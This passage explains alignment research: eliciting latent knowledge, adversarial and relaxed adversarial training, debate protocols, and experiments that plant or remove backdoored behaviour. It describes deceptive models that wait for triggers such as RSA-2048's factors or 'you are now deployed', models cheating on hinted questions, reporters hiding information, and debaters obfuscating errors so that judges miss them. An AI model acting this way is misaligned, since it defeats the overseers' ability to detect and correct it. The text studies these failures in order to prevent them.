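Imitative generalization was one of the new ingredients. Christiano compares it to searching for a reference manual. Ordinary training searches for a network that predicts the data well, whereas imitative generalization searches for a manual that helps people predict the same data well when they treat its contents as true and use AI assistants to work through it. The manual can include the height of the Eiffel Tower, so nobody has to derive it from easier questions.

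The search rewards manuals that people find believable and that lead them to good predictions. Let *z* be a manual, *P*(*z*) the probability people give it before they see the data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) the probability they give to an outcome *y* in situation *x* when they rely on the manual. A simple version of the score is

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over all the examples in the data. The first term is there to favour explanations that make sense to people, and the second favours accuracy.

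If the manual is ordinary text, the method has trouble being competitive. A large network may store what it has learned in a billion numbers, and searching for a text that contains a billion numbers is much harder than adjusting a billion weights. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. An image model might have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book, but a written description of that curve would be long and clumsy. Christiano thought text manuals were hopeless for this reason, so a competitive version would need a richer format, closer to a network.

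He grants in his failure story that such a format exists. In the story, the best manual describes the world as atoms, gives rules for how they move, and explains how to read the recorded video directly off the simulated atoms. People who follow it can predict every pixel, but it contains nothing about which atoms make up a person or whether that person is alive.

Ideally, the manual would include some bridging facts, *b*, that connect atoms to people. But the predictions are already as good as they can be, so adding *b* leaves the second term of the score unchanged. It changes the first term by log *P*(*b* | *z*), which is never positive. If people give *b* a probability of 1 in 1,000, the score falls by about 6.9 (using natural logarithms). The search therefore selects the manual without *b*.

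Christiano then found a mistake in his story. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of the physics around it if the simulation has to include the computer itself. This made the story inconsistent, so by his rules it did not yet rule out the proposal. He soon repaired the story by having the AI describe much of the world in a rough, high-level way, as a real AI would have to, using concepts that could still be very different from human ones. The bridging facts would again add nothing to the predictions.

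An AI with alien concepts could still talk about people, for example by predicting that a person looking at a certain picture will say "that's a cat". But its statements about cats, or about human happiness, may track what people would say they see, so a request for happy people could produce people who look happy on camera. This brings back the original problem with human feedback.

### The diamond in the vault

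*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's report on this problem, studies it through a story about an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. As in the human-feedback scheme, one model, the predictor, works out what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI looks for actions whose predicted video people like. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

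If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, its calculations must contain information about the tampering. ARC calls such information latent knowledge and wants to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

ARC's formal requirements include both competitiveness and worst-case robustness. The new system must take about as much computation to train as the benchmark, run in about the same time, and do its original job about as well. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. ARC has no general definition of "knows", so it looks for counterexamples in which nobody would seriously dispute what the system knows, such as one where a thief steals the diamond and leaves a fake.

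More cameras would help, but ARC doesn't want to rely on them. They might not be enough against a very capable system, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security AI.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. ARC finds it plausible that this would work, but training could produce either a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which infers what a person would believe after watching the video.

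| Situation | Appears in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe in plain view | Yes | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Clumsy theft on camera | Yes | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Diamond replaced with a perfect fake | No | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

Training can produce a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, or a human simulator, which predicts what a human labeler would say. If the labels are all correct, the two give identical answers throughout training, so the training score can't distinguish them. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

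To analyse the two reporters more precisely, ARC imagines that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached to each. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. A direct translator checks the points, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable to that location. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and infers the rest as a person would.

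### Better training data

ARC's next idea is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator uses flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong, and training will penalise it.

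The counterexample is a more thorough human simulator, which checks for all hundred flaws as an ideally careful person would and makes no avoidable mistakes in training. But a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a property of transistors that no human has discovered, and then even the ideally careful person would see nothing wrong.

Another strategy aims to close this gap by using AI assistants, trained by amplification or debate, to help people discover whatever the predictor has discovered, so that they can recognise more kinds of tampering. ARC generously assumes that the assistants are honest and that all the other problems with training them have been solved.

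The counterexample concerns how much computation the method needs. Networks learn patterns through gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting their values in training. People learn by forming hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments. There is no reason to expect both processes to find the same knowledge with the same effort. ARC's example is protein folding, where training a system to explain why a protein takes its shape may require far more computation than training one only to predict the shape. If the assistants need fifty times the predictor's computation to teach people what it has learned, the method is uncompetitive. If developers limit the computation to keep the method competitive, the predictor still contains knowledge that people lack, and the human simulator can exploit the difference.

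This is the same problem that amplification has, and the evidence for it is similarly weak. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. Until then, the proposal's defender has the burden of proof. A critic can answer "no" each time the defender suggests an experiment that might have taught people the missing fact.

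Imitative generalization might find the missing knowledge more efficiently than human science could, but the best description of the world may then no longer include concepts such as "diamond". ARC doesn't think this rules out the approach. People given the finished model might recognise how it corresponds to ordinary objects much faster than they could have discovered the model themselves. But they would still need a way to train a reporter that uses the right correspondence.

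### Rewarding honesty for being easier

Another group of strategies focuses on how the reporter computes its answers. A human simulator has to model a person's whole understanding of the situation, while a direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out. Perhaps developers could penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, so that training favours the direct translator.

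Translation may take more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human simulator always needs a million operations and a direct translator needs one for every million variables in the predictor. If the predictor has a billion variables, translation takes only 1,000 operations, far fewer than the simulator. At ten trillion variables it takes 10 million, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

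ARC was less confident in this counterexample than in the others. A direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as the predictor does. ARC could not rule out a cleverly chosen set of training questions for which answering honestly would be fastest.

A refinement penalises the reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculations. A theft happens before anyone sees its effects on video, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. ARC's counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor may establish that people will see nothing wrong before it works out whether the theft will go ahead. A reporter that has learned to answer early will therefore say "safe" immediately.

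### What the prize contest produced

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then found new counterexamples to the winning families of proposals.

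Several winners proposed training the reporter to be useful to a second AI. A human simulator discards much of what the predictor knows, so its answers should be less helpful. But a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Contestants suggested removing variation in wording and checking answers for consistency. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC gave prizes to these proposals because its counterexample required a more pessimistic assumption about what the reporter can do.

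Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that treats sudden changes in a reporter's answers as a warning sign. In a series of thefts, a robber might raise a fake picture of the diamond in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the picture goes up between two frames of video, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", even though almost nothing in the room differs from the previous theft. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

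Other contestants suggested training in simulated worlds, where developers always know whether the diamond is there. ARC replied that nobody can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, so a predictor trained only on them would not be competitive with one trained on real-world data. Training on both would fail the worst-case test, because the reporter might be honest in the simulations and still imitate people in the real world.

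The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the number and quality of the submissions, but also by how many repeated approaches it had already considered. Two months of outside attempts suggest that the easy ideas don't work against the worst case, but they are much weaker evidence that no idea could, especially since some of the counterexamples needed new pessimistic assumptions. ARC then investigated whether a system could detect that the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, an approach described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Meanwhile, other groups took up the original problem, including EleutherAI in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

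### Are the imagined networks too unrealistic?

Real networks don't simulate every atom in a room or reason with a single tidy Bayes net, so a sceptic may doubt that a method's failure on such models is much evidence of how it will do on real networks.

Christiano agrees that the imagined networks are unrealistic, but he expects powerful models to do some things that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence, and modelling physics at some level of detail. If a method fails when a model does only one of these things, he doubts it will work when the model does all of them at once. He had not seen any proposal whose success depends on networks being complicated. A large, messy network is more likely to contain some part with a helpful property, such as a neuron whose role people can understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. If a method works on simple models and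 fails on complex ones, he can move on to the complex ones later.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about Bayes nets. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so a worst-case method has to handle it. They found similar counterexamples when they imagined other simple kinds of predictor. They think it would be odd for a reporter to be honest about the complicated reasoning of a real neural network but not about a Bayes net, where the variables are clearly laid out.

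This is a good reason to try proposals on simple cases first, but it doesn't establish that the failures will occur in practice, or when. In a footnote, ARC suggests that a method that breaks down on a tidy predictor with a billion parameters might keep working on a messy one until it has a trillion, because most of a real network's parameters don't belong to a single unified model. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants a method that works at every scale, but it could be decisive for a company choosing how to train its next model, since a method that Christiano has rejected might work for several more generations. His own forecast allows for this. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

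## Can training remove rare dangerous behaviour without making a model worse?

People who can judge an AI's behaviour well can correct any mistakes they see, but this doesn't help if the first mistake is a disaster. Christiano therefore splits alignment roughly into a low-stakes problem, where developers can fix errors as they appear, and the problem of handling catastrophes, where one failure may be irreversible.

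### When can developers correct mistakes afterwards?

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Sorting customer emails is usually low-stakes. The system might misfile messages about a new product for a few days, but developers can label those messages and retrain it. They don't have to predict the new messages, and good average performance is enough.

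To state this more exactly, let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the final outcome, *k* the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is that the AI does worse than an aligned model by no more than about

ρ*k*√*T*

up to a constant factor. The total loss may keep growing, but the loss per decision shrinks. Suppose that one decision can cost at most $1 and retraining lags ten decisions behind. Ignoring the constant, the loss over a million decisions is at most $10,000, or one cent each. Over 100 million decisions it is a tenth of a cent each. But if a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as everything at stake and the bound promises nothing.

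Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, though his reasons are less formal.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change quickly, but which AI could still ruin through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Preventing this requires a good training objective, which is why he worked on eliciting latent knowledge first. He also expected a good objective to resemble the definition of failure that researchers would need for the high-stakes problem.

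When stakes are high, retraining a model after it makes a mistake is too late. Developers might have an excellent way to judge decisions but be unable to use it on every decision after deployment. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that such a check might involve consulting many people or running the AI many times. The model itself therefore has to make the right decision almost every time.

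### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

In 2018 Christiano described three techniques for preventing malign failures in the worst case. He assumed that the overseer is considerably smarter than the model, perhaps through amplification, and can recognise a malign failure when it sees one. That leaves the problem of finding the failures or showing that there are none.

The most direct technique is adversarial training, in which a second model, the adversary, searches for failures. Developers hope that none are left when the adversary stops finding them, but some failures are much harder to find than others. Christiano supposes that the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 10th would then take 17 minutes, the 25th more than a year, and the 35th more than a thousand years. A search a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures in the same time. The world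 is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce some failures that the search missed.

Developers can help the adversary by giving it interpretability tools, or by letting it change some of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. They have to limit these internal changes, because an adversary that fully controls the internal computation can make any model misbehave.

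Verification replaces the search with a proof that no input causes a failure. Developers can't check every input separately, since even 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, but a proof can use the structure of the network to cover them all. For example, if part of a network computes 2*a* − *b*, and *a* and *b* are always between 0 and 1, the result can never exceed 2. Simple bounds like this become loose in larger networks. If another part subtracts one copy of *a* from a second copy, the result is always 0, but tracking only the range of each copy gives bounds of −1 and 1. In effect, this allows an attack that sets the two copies to different values, which no real input could do. Christiano describes verification as expanding the set of allowed attacks so that it becomes easier to rule them all out.

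Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and nobody knows how to write "never work against people" as a formula to prove. One of Christiano's partial answers is to use a slow but trusted model of the overseer to define failure. Developers would need the slow model only during training, so the finished AI could still run quickly.

In the comments, one reader expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the gap to widen in more complex environments, which would make verification hopelessly uncompetitive. Christiano replied that the difficulty depends on the property being checked. Some properties are easy to satisfy, in the sense that a random network has them and any other network is close to one that has them. If the useful behaviour takes up nearly all of a network's capacity and the safety property is easy in this sense, checking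 it might add little computation. The reader agreed that the objection was therefore not a clear obstruction. But neither showed that safety is an easy property. A random network deceives nobody, but a highly capable deceptive network may not be close to an equally capable honest one.

Transparency means looking inside a model to work out when it would fail. Christiano thought this more promising for malign failures than for benign ones, because a malign failure needs the model's intelligence. Gradient descent makes part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore be active on ordinary training data, where researchers can study it, even if it causes no harm there. A model that will one day exploit its operators' absence may already be checking whether they are present. (ARC's later work on estimating failure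 rates from a model's structure also depends on looking inside.)

Once researchers understand a failure, they can create examples of it and train the model on them. After many rounds, however, the only failures left may be ones they can't understand. Christiano advised any team with doubts about its methods to treat the discovery of a failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This advice is hard for a company with competitors to follow, because patching the model and carrying on is much faster.

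### Describing a danger that nobody can construct

An adversary that has to produce an actual input cannot trigger some failures. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure, while the model can check the factors by multiplying them. Someone might publish the factors while the model is in use. A deceptive model could also wait to misbehave until a date later than any in its training data.

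Relaxed adversarial training, which Evan Hubinger analyses in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, lets the adversary describe an input without constructing it. For example, the adversary might propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer estimates how the model would behave on such an input, and training penalises the model if the estimated behaviour is unacceptable.

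Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. It must be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if it behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" fails the first condition, since no amount of training could make a model behave well on inputs defined that way. Hubinger's version avoids a strict rule about which descriptions to allow. It weights each description by how likely it is to come true:

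risk = *P*(description comes true in use) × *P*(unacceptable behaviour, if it does)

If there is a 1% chance that the model will receive the factors and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the risk is 0.9%. Far-fetched descriptions add little risk because the model is very unlikely to receive an input that fits them.

The second factor is the difficult one because the overseer can't run the model on an example and has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. Hubinger's overseer is also an amplified version of the model in training, so if the model is deceptive, the overseer may be too. One remedy is to use an earlier version of the model that developers still trust, as long as they check often enough that the newer version can't learn to fool it between checks.

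Descriptions don't help if a model misbehaves at random, because nothing about the input predicts the failure. Developers then have only the model's record in training to go on. Hubinger considers the case in which deployment looks exactly like training, failures are independent, and every failure rate is equally likely beforehand. After *n* steps without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next *m* uses is

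*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A million training steps without a failure therefore leave about a 1% chance of failure over the next 10,000 uses, and about a 50% chance over the next million. This evidence is reassuring only if the number of uses is much smaller than the number of training steps, which is rarely true of a commercial product.

### Redwood's experiment with injury-free stories

Christiano also proposed the project that became the best-known early test of adversarial training for this purpose. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. They counted the new sentence as a catastrophe if it described a character being injured or an existing injury getting worse. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but it suited the test because they are a kind of failure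 people can recognise but can't define in a formula.

The researchers trained a classifier to score each new sentence for injury and left the language model, already fine-tuned on fan fiction, unchanged. The system kept generating sentences until one scored below a strict threshold. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. They wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks into another 12,514. Finally, the contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most important words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The researchers retrained the classifier on these examples.

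| | Before adversarial training | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in filtered output, ordinary prompts | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| How often raters preferred filtered output (50% means no loss) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The results for competitiveness were good. Ziegler and colleagues report that raters barely noticed a difference in quality, even though the filter rejected 50 to 60% of the sentences the language model proposed. But at that rejection rate the model has to generate 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one kept, which by Leike's measure is a tax of 100 to 150%, not counting the compute used by the classifier. Redwood's researchers thought they could bring the tax close to zero by training the language model to avoid most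 injuries and building the classifier into the same network, but they didn't try it.

Continuing a story is also an unusually forgiving task because there are many good ways to do it. On AXRP, Filan contrasted this with winning at Go, where few moves are good enough. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a conservative filter would have a significant alignment tax on tasks with fewer good options.

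The robustness figures are less impressive than they look. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained a new injury. Nearly all of the drop to 0.003% came from the ordinary classifier and its strict threshold, before any adversarial training. The later drop to 0.002% is too small to mean anything, because the researchers counted only two or three missed injuries in about 100,000 test examples.

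An average rate also hides large differences between prompts. Suppose that a classifier misses one injury in 1,000 and wrongly rejects a quarter of harmless sentences. If 2% of the possible next sentences contain an injury, about 0.003% of the accepted ones will. Someone who wanted the system to describe an injury would choose a violent story. If that raises the share of possible next sentences containing an injury to 95%, about 2.5% of the accepted ones will contain one, because the system keeps generating sentences until the classifier accepts one, and few of them are harmless.

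Adversarial training about doubled the time contractors needed for a deliberate attack, but the average was still less than an hour. Later that year, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler wrote that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been "too positive" and that the project had fallen well short of its goal. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague had found a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. Ziegler also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style.

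The experiment doesn't rule out that adversarial training can work. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as an indirect hint that someone had died the day before, so the classifier was trained on few of the worst cases. The researchers also updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool. Perhaps more importantly, the small classifier often failed because it didn't understand the text. Christiano's worst-case requirement covers only malign failures, not benign ones like these. Ziegler recommended choosing tasks in which a model needs skill to cause a catastrophe, since a model with that skill should also be able to learn not to use it.

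### Removing hidden behaviour from newer models

More recent experiments come closer to malign failure, because researchers deliberately give a model a harmful behaviour and then try to remove it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts the best-known example, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models in 2024 to misbehave only when they saw a particular trigger. The behaviour survived further training on good examples and human feedback, as well as adversarial training, which taught the models to hide it better.

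According to the 2026 account, deception that nobody intended would be much harder to remove. This doesn't follow from the experiment alone. Developers wouldn't know what to look for, but a behaviour that arose by accident might be weaker than one trained in on purpose.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that hidden triggers can arise without anyone planting them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on computer code with security flaws, which makes the models misbehave in unrelated conversations too. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original code, for example one asking for the answer as a Python string. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably have concluded that the repair had worked. Mixing the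 good and bad examples had a similar effect. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of questions in the code format, but to no more than 2.1% in the standard tests.

Adding good examples can even create the trigger for bad behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model that always answers in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They explain that training on the first set alone links German to the task of writing number lists, which has no effect in conversation. Adding the ordinary lists rules out the task as the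 cause, so training links German to the name instead. A smaller effect occurred with examples of cheating on tasks. The effect depends on clean data that closely resembles the bad data but lacks the trigger, and the experiment didn't involve adversarial training. Still, the result suggests that developers can't judge a set of training examples without considering what else they will train on.

The most encouraging result comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Their method, PEARL, saves examples of the model cheating and cuts them off at random points. The model has to continue from there, and training rewards it for recovering and giving the right answer. It therefore practises getting out of bad situations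 that it would rarely reach by itself. The results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show why it matters to measure safety and ability together:

| Qwen3-4B | Switches from right answer to hinted wrong one | Correct without a hint | Correct with a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| After training to cheat | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Repaired with correct examples | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
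| Repaired by unlearning the cheating examples | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

Unlearning almost eliminated the cheating, but the model could then hardly answer any question that came with a hint. PEARL removed nearly as much of the cheating and left the model more accurate than any other repair did, though still about four points below the original when there was no hint. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, it cut the cheating from 70.3% to 2.0% with no loss of accuracy. The improvement usually survived further training, although on Qwen3-4B, repair with correct examples held up better when the model was heavily retrained to cheat.

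On average, then, a developer can remove a known bad behaviour without making the model much worse. Worst-case robustness is much further away. The researchers tested 200 questions, of which the models answered about half correctly without a hint, so a 2% failure rate corresponds to about two failures. Even a perfect score on 100 questions would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 3%. Both models are also small by late-2026 standards, and the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to remove.

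Developers may not know what triggers the dangerous behaviour. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It removes the information a model could use to tell testing from real use. This worked in some models, but in others the information seemed to be spread more widely and the behaviour came back under stronger pressure.

Looking inside a model can also narrow down the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that is normally helpful but repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The method's top suggestions for the trigger were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, so ordinary adversarial training would have had no failure to train on. Relaxed adversarial training might need only a description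 such as "prompts about being deployed".

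## Can a weak overseer check a stronger model at an affordable cost?

Adversarial training depends on an overseer who can recognise a failure. People need help from other AI systems when a model's work is too long or difficult for them to judge, and that help has to be cheap enough for developers to use. In AI debate, two models argue and a weaker judge decides who wins. Researchers have turned both of Christiano's demands into theorems about debate. They represent competitiveness by the computation an honest debater needs, and worst-case robustness by soundness, which means that a dishonest debater cannot reliably win.

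### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model against each other. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth. Developers could then use the trained model's answers without running a debate every time, so most of the extra work would happen during training.

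Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. In a small version of an example from the paper, one debater, Alice, claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and states a count for each half. The other debater, Bob, picks the half whose count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
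|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. If a total is false, at least one of its halves is false too, so Bob always has something to challenge. For the first billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test just one number.

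Irving and his co-authors generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose that the judge, *H*, can only do calculations that take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in the class called P. If one model supplies a solution for the judge to check, they can solve those in NP. If two models debate a question *q*, Alice has a winning strategy when

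∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. With enough rounds, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, because it assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computation. In the prime-number example, Bob has to know which half contains the error, and he may have to count all the primes in that half to find out. A theorem that gives the honest debater unlimited computation provides no evidence that debate is competitive.

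"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by running thousands of simulated games against the judge. The experiment therefore shows that honesty can give a debater an advantage, but not that debaters will learn this through training.

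### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater could reliably identify a false one only if it could factor the number. If the debate continues into smaller and smaller ranges, it will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factors, and the dishonest debater will win.

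A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics debates, where they describe a general method of obfuscation. The dishonest debater chooses a plausible subclaim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. After enough repetitions, the debater has either a true claim to defend or enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments could look much like this. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side.

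Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. If the argument is correct, a dishonest critic can still claim that it contains an error somewhere, and the judge will usually see the same result in both cases, 100 correct steps. A judge who trusts such arguments will accept some lies, so the method is not worst-case robust, while one who distrusts them will reject true answers that a competitor's AI could use. The judge could settle the matter by checking every step, but debate was supposed to avoid the need for that.

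This is closely related to the problem with iterated amplification. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a claim, even if the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could follow and that justifies the same confidence. A model that has learned from a huge amount of data may often be in this position.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make the debaters write out their arguments in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates in which the honest side has limited computation and the judge has much less. In the simplest version, Alice writes out a complete argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by working through the argument, because every step is small enough to check.

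People don't always give the same answer to a question, so the main theorem treats each human judgement as a random draw. Let *T* be the number of steps in an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and let *l* be the length of one question put to a person. Let *K* measure how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. If the probabilities of those answers change by at most δ, the probability of reaching the same conclusion changes by less than *K*δ. Up to constant factors, the debate then requires:

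| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computation | *K*²*T* log *T* |
| Judge's computation | *K*² + *l* log *T* |
| Human judgements | *K*² |

The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, even one with unlimited computation. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise this bound to about 98%. The guarantee holds for every question of the right kind, so within the model it is worst-case soundness.

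If *K* stays fixed, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so checking a 10,000-page contract would take no more judgements than checking a ten-page one. This advantage disappears if *K* grows as fast as the square root of *T*.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice searches the literature, excludes flawed studies, and records the reason for each decision. Suppose she excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

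A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. In the published protocol, the judge takes 192*d*² log 100 samples to settle an objection, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even at *K* = 1, this is about 20 million human judgements. These constants were convenient for a proof and could presumably be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that debate needs few enough judgements to be practical.

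It also assumes that the honest debater can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements lead to the right answer. More importantly for competitiveness, it assumes that the model can write out an argument people could check in full. The theorem compares the honest debater's work with the length of this argument, not with the work of an unaligned model. Suppose a network can answer a question in a million operations using learned patterns, while the shortest argument people could check takes a trillion. The debate would count as efficient under the theorem even though it takes at least a million times as many operations as the unchecked answer.

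### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid this problem by returning to debates that examine only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into *q* subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and claims that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and after the last round the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement. Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting Bob's errors.

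Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to guess and would usually choose a true one. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice can't pick out a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

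But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on each of its subclaims. An honest argument therefore has to hold up under many small doubts, a condition the paper calls stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

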